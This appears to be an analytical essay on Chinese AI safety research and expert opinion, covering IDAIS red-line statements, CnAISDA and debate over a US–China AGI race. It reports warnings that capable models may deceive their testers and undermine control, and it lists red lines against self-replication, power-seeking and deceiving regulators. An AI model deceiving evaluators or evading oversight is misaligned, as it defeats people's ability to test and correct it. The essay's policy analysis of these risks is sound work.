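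One difficulty in comparing Concordia's 57 papers with an American total is deciding which papers are Chinese. The index that Caixin describes put international collaboration between institutions at 29.9%, and such collaboration is common in safety research. In 2025 researchers from Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton to test whether protein-design models would reproduce known toxins and viral proteins. They got the models to do so in up to 70% of attempts. That paper could reasonably be counted in both countries' totals. The list of key groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* also includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were based in the United States.

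Concordia's database also covers only work with a substantial Chinese contribution, so it has no American figure for comparison. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rules to American papers, including the exclusion of work on small models, which would remove a lot of Western interpretability research too. It would also have to account for unpublished company work. A laboratory that spends months testing a model and releases it with one long safety report would add at most one paper to the count, while a university group could add three by varying a single benchmark.

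## What Chinese scientists say about AI risk, and how Loke reads expert opinion

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi have put their names to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that the government isn't racing to build it. These claims are about different groups, so both could be true.

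### Yao on deception, Zeng on superintelligence

Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and is dean of two AI and computing schools at Tsinghua University. At the 2024 World AI Conference he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him as concluding that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought this could happen because of the nature of the machines or because malicious people used them.

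In June 2025 he was more specific about how things might go wrong: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to negotiate, so it selected quotations that support that view. Deception is a serious problem for safety evaluations, because a model that can mislead its testers could pass every test despite being unsafe.

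A month later Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected. According to *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), he added that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in the right order, but nobody has a comparable proof that a chatbot will never help someone poison another person. This criticism is close to Yao's own expertise, since he won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. He gave no date or probability for a catastrophe, and he expected people everywhere to live better if safety governance works.

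Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. His long-term worry was that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that doing so might take decades. He said in a March 2024 interview with Concordia that such a system might see humans the way humans see ants.

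Zeng's position had barely changed by April 2026, when he appeared on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. He said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing it. This claim doesn't depend on superintelligence being close.

Both men want limits on AI development. Zeng signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In a paper on existential risk, Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose "red lines" that would constrain advanced AI systems and the people and organisations behind them. Zeng also endorsed AI Red Lines, an international appeal from September 2025, and called for "unity of knowing and acting" from humans and AI alike. Yao went further that October by signing a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, that calls for a ban on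 developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Zhang signed as well, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

### Zhang and the international dialogues

Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). His position is easiest to follow through statements he signed with others, so it is less certain that he chose their exact wording than that Yao chose the wording of his "new species" speech.

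In 2023 Zhang and Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October Zhang, Yao and the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At these meetings, scientists and governance experts spend a few days drafting a joint statement and sometimes present it to officials.

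The best-known statement came from the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five things that no AI system should do:

- **Replicate or improve itself** without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Seek power**, by taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
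- **Assist weapon development**, by substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or by violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Carry out cyberattacks** on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deceive** its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The line on weapons concerns the ability an AI system adds, as in Biden's executive order. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the hardest decisions for later. Under the statement's proposals, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, and governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds.

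The Beijing signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Venice statement that September proposed independent global funds that would eventually reach the same proportion. Gardels reproduces the statement at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. If alignment teams at the leading Chinese companies are as small as CMLKevin and Sun estimate, those companies spend far less than a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

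The comparison with nuclear technology has also changed. The Beijing statement cited Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments to avert thermonuclear catastrophe. The London statement of April 2026, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), instead cited Chernobyl, an accident that devastated the civilian nuclear industry. This comparison could persuade even an official or company founder who cares only about AI's economic benefits.

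Yao has signed all five statements, but the record for the other two is less complete. IDAIS's directory of participants lists Zhang as a Venice signatory, but the Venice list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* omits him. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as London signatories.

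| Statement | Yao | Zhang | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Lists disagree | Signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| London, April 2026 | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |

The statements have come to focus more on the near term. In Shanghai the scientists said that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. In London they predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some cyberattack capabilities once limited to states. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and treated both kinds of misuse as a warning about loss of control.

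The London proposals would be awkward for China's AI companies because many of their leading models are open-weight. The signatories want a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, that requires testing and delayed release for models with dangerous cyber capabilities. They say delay matters most for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

### An institute that speaks mainly to foreigners

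Yao and Zeng also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Two other members of the circle are closer to government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA was a coalition of existing institutions, apparently with no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had over 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. Some members of CnAISDA, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, test models themselves, but the association's main job was to represent China abroad. Its website seemed to be only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", an order the Chinese name reverses.

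Singer and colleagues think that the founders' concern about catastrophe is genuine, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They describe the group as a minority in a policy world mostly concerned with development and competitiveness. Loke had described a similar motive to Cartwright and Rhodes a few months before the launch, saying that China wanted its own "name card" in international governance, which meant bringing good proposals and looking like a responsible developer.

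### The argument in The Wire China

In The Wire China, Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh dispute the American belief that the US and China are racing to AGI. They say most influential Chinese policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh also think it is unclear whether China's top leaders even want AGI as it is usually defined.

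Most of their evidence is about what the government was doing instead. It was helping firms of all sizes get computing power and data, and promoting AI use across the economy through its AI+ Initiative. Both were part of a larger effort to move China away from growth based on cheap exports. The Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform led to a law in April 2025 promising private companies stronger protection. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, the kind of concentrated state effort that some Americans were urging on their own government.

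As evidence of interest in safety and cooperation, they cite work on a national AI law, the 2024 resolution's proposal for an AI security oversight system, CnAISDA, and the global governance plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. They think American companies use fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

They concede several obstacles. Chinese models censor political topics, and Americans worry about Chinese companies' influence on standards relevant to facial recognition and surveillance. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The US has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a leading research institute and CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist. American experts have said export controls make cooperation on AI governance harder.

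The claim about advisers matters most and is the hardest to check, because the article names none of them and gives no count. Yao's remark about AGI arriving faster than expected is evidence against the claim, but one eminent exception doesn't disprove a claim about "most" advisers.

The article's two main claims are also in some tension. If Chinese advisers think AGI is a long way off, they have less reason to hurry into agreements about losing control of it. But China gains standing from taking part in the talks, and many of the risks don't depend on AGI, which partly resolves the tension. A government can doubt that superintelligence is coming and still want to stop criminals from using AI to attack a power grid.

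### What Loke told the podcast about company leaders

Part 2 of Loke's interview with Cartwright and Rhodes is more about company leaders than policy advisers. As in part 1, the transcript sometimes mislabels speakers. For example, it attributes a line to Loke in an opening chat that the hosts recorded about two months after interviewing her. But the longer answers under her name fit the questions.

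Loke had followed at least two panels at which the heads of Chinese AI companies discussed risk. The speakers debated whether to speed up AI or put catastrophic risk first, and the then head of BAAI said that China took a more centrist position. Loke thought everyone was "pretty concerned" except the head of the internet security company 360, who stressed that China must not fall behind. She said many people in China shared that view, but that a more nuanced position was becoming popular, in which development and governance support each other.

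She also said that Zhipu's leadership seriously considered copying OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling systems smarter than people. OpenAI had disbanded its own team by then. Loke thought Chinese companies followed Western debates so closely that they might relax if American laboratories decided safety could wait. This suggests that Chinese concern about AI risk comes partly from the West and could fade more easily as a result.

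Panel remarks are also weak evidence of what executives believe. Chinese executives know, as Loke pointed out, that their government cares about controllable AI, so they have a reason to sound careful in public. She wanted the companies to be more vocal. *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* reports that a DeepSeek executive raised a different worry in public in 2025, warning that AI could take over the rest of human work within 10 to 20 years.

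Two draft AI laws by Chinese legal scholars were better evidence of expert concern. One would create a category of "critical AI", defined partly by the computing power used in training. AGI developers in that category would have to invest in aligning their systems with human values, test them regularly and report the results to designated bodies. The other would require all developers of foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, to report safety tests. Loke stressed that neither draft was final, and that competition with the United States made governments more hesitant to regulate.

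### Is China racing after all?

There is a good case against Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Zhipu has pursued AGI for years, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his company's goal. Xi and Li Qiang both met Liang in early 2025 rather than discouraging him. Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI in 2023, although the Chinese term for AGI was still ambiguous then. The wording of the national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to reconcile with their view. Chinese companies have also kept up technically. As of late 2026, they make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the strongest American systems.

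The Wire China article also judges the two countries by different standards. It judges China mainly by its government's priorities, but describes the American race as one between companies. If Chinese companies count too, Zhipu and DeepSeek are also racing, though with less money and fewer chips.

Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that scale matters, since American companies are collectively investing hundreds of billions of dollars and telling their government that the country's future depends on winning. A Chinese founder's ambition doesn't commit the state to anything. A government that wanted AI in every factory would also welcome DeepSeek and the open-weight models, which help other firms adopt AI whether or not AGI ever arrives.

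This is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim, that in 2025 the Chinese state had not organised itself to reach AGI first. The Five-Year Plan weakens even that claim, though naming a goal is far from running a crash programme. There would be clearer signs of a state-led race if the government directed scarce chips to one laboratory or nationalised a company such as Zhipu. Loke raised nationalisation as an open question in the podcast.

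The claim about cooperation has held up better. In July 2026 Xi called for a global governance framework based on consensus, and for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. But some in Beijing distrust the Western account of the risks. In a September 2025 essay for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong Ting argued that defining AI risk had itself become a strategic contest. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling it. Fu Ying leads the center, and its deputy director, Xiao Qian, had called a few months earlier for US–China trust to address existential risks.

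### Whom the signatories speak for

Nobody has surveyed Chinese AI scientists in a way that would show how many agree with Yao. The IDAIS lists include academics and company leaders, such as Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, who both signed the Beijing red lines. But the organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think AI risk is exaggerated are less likely to come.

The lists also show how closely connected these people are. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the Shanghai statement, as did Brian Tse, the head of Concordia, and Saad Siddiqui, who works for the organisation that runs the dialogues and is the lead author of the comparison of documents that Loke co-wrote. According to AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng jointly chaired its inauguration. Because of these ties, an IDAIS statement, a Concordia report and an article by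 Ó hÉigeartaigh are not independent confirmations that Chinese experts are worried. The ties don't make their reports wrong, and people need contacts to learn what Chinese experts think.

A small group could still matter a great deal. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that leading intellectuals are worth following because their ideas help shape Chinese policy, not all of which comes from Xi. The signatories have access to senior officials, whom they met after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. The organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other experts in July 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen told them AI was a strategic priority for the city's development.

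Influence is harder to show. Singer and colleagues thought the CnAISDA group might be affecting the leadership's thinking, because a Politburo study session in April 2025 warned of unprecedented risks and called for monitoring and emergency response. Later official texts on loss of control are consistent with this, but officials could also have picked up the concern from foreign news.

Two CAICT officials, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the Shanghai statement, and Wei directs CAICT's AI institute. But CAICT's report four months later gave loss of control only a medium-to-low priority.
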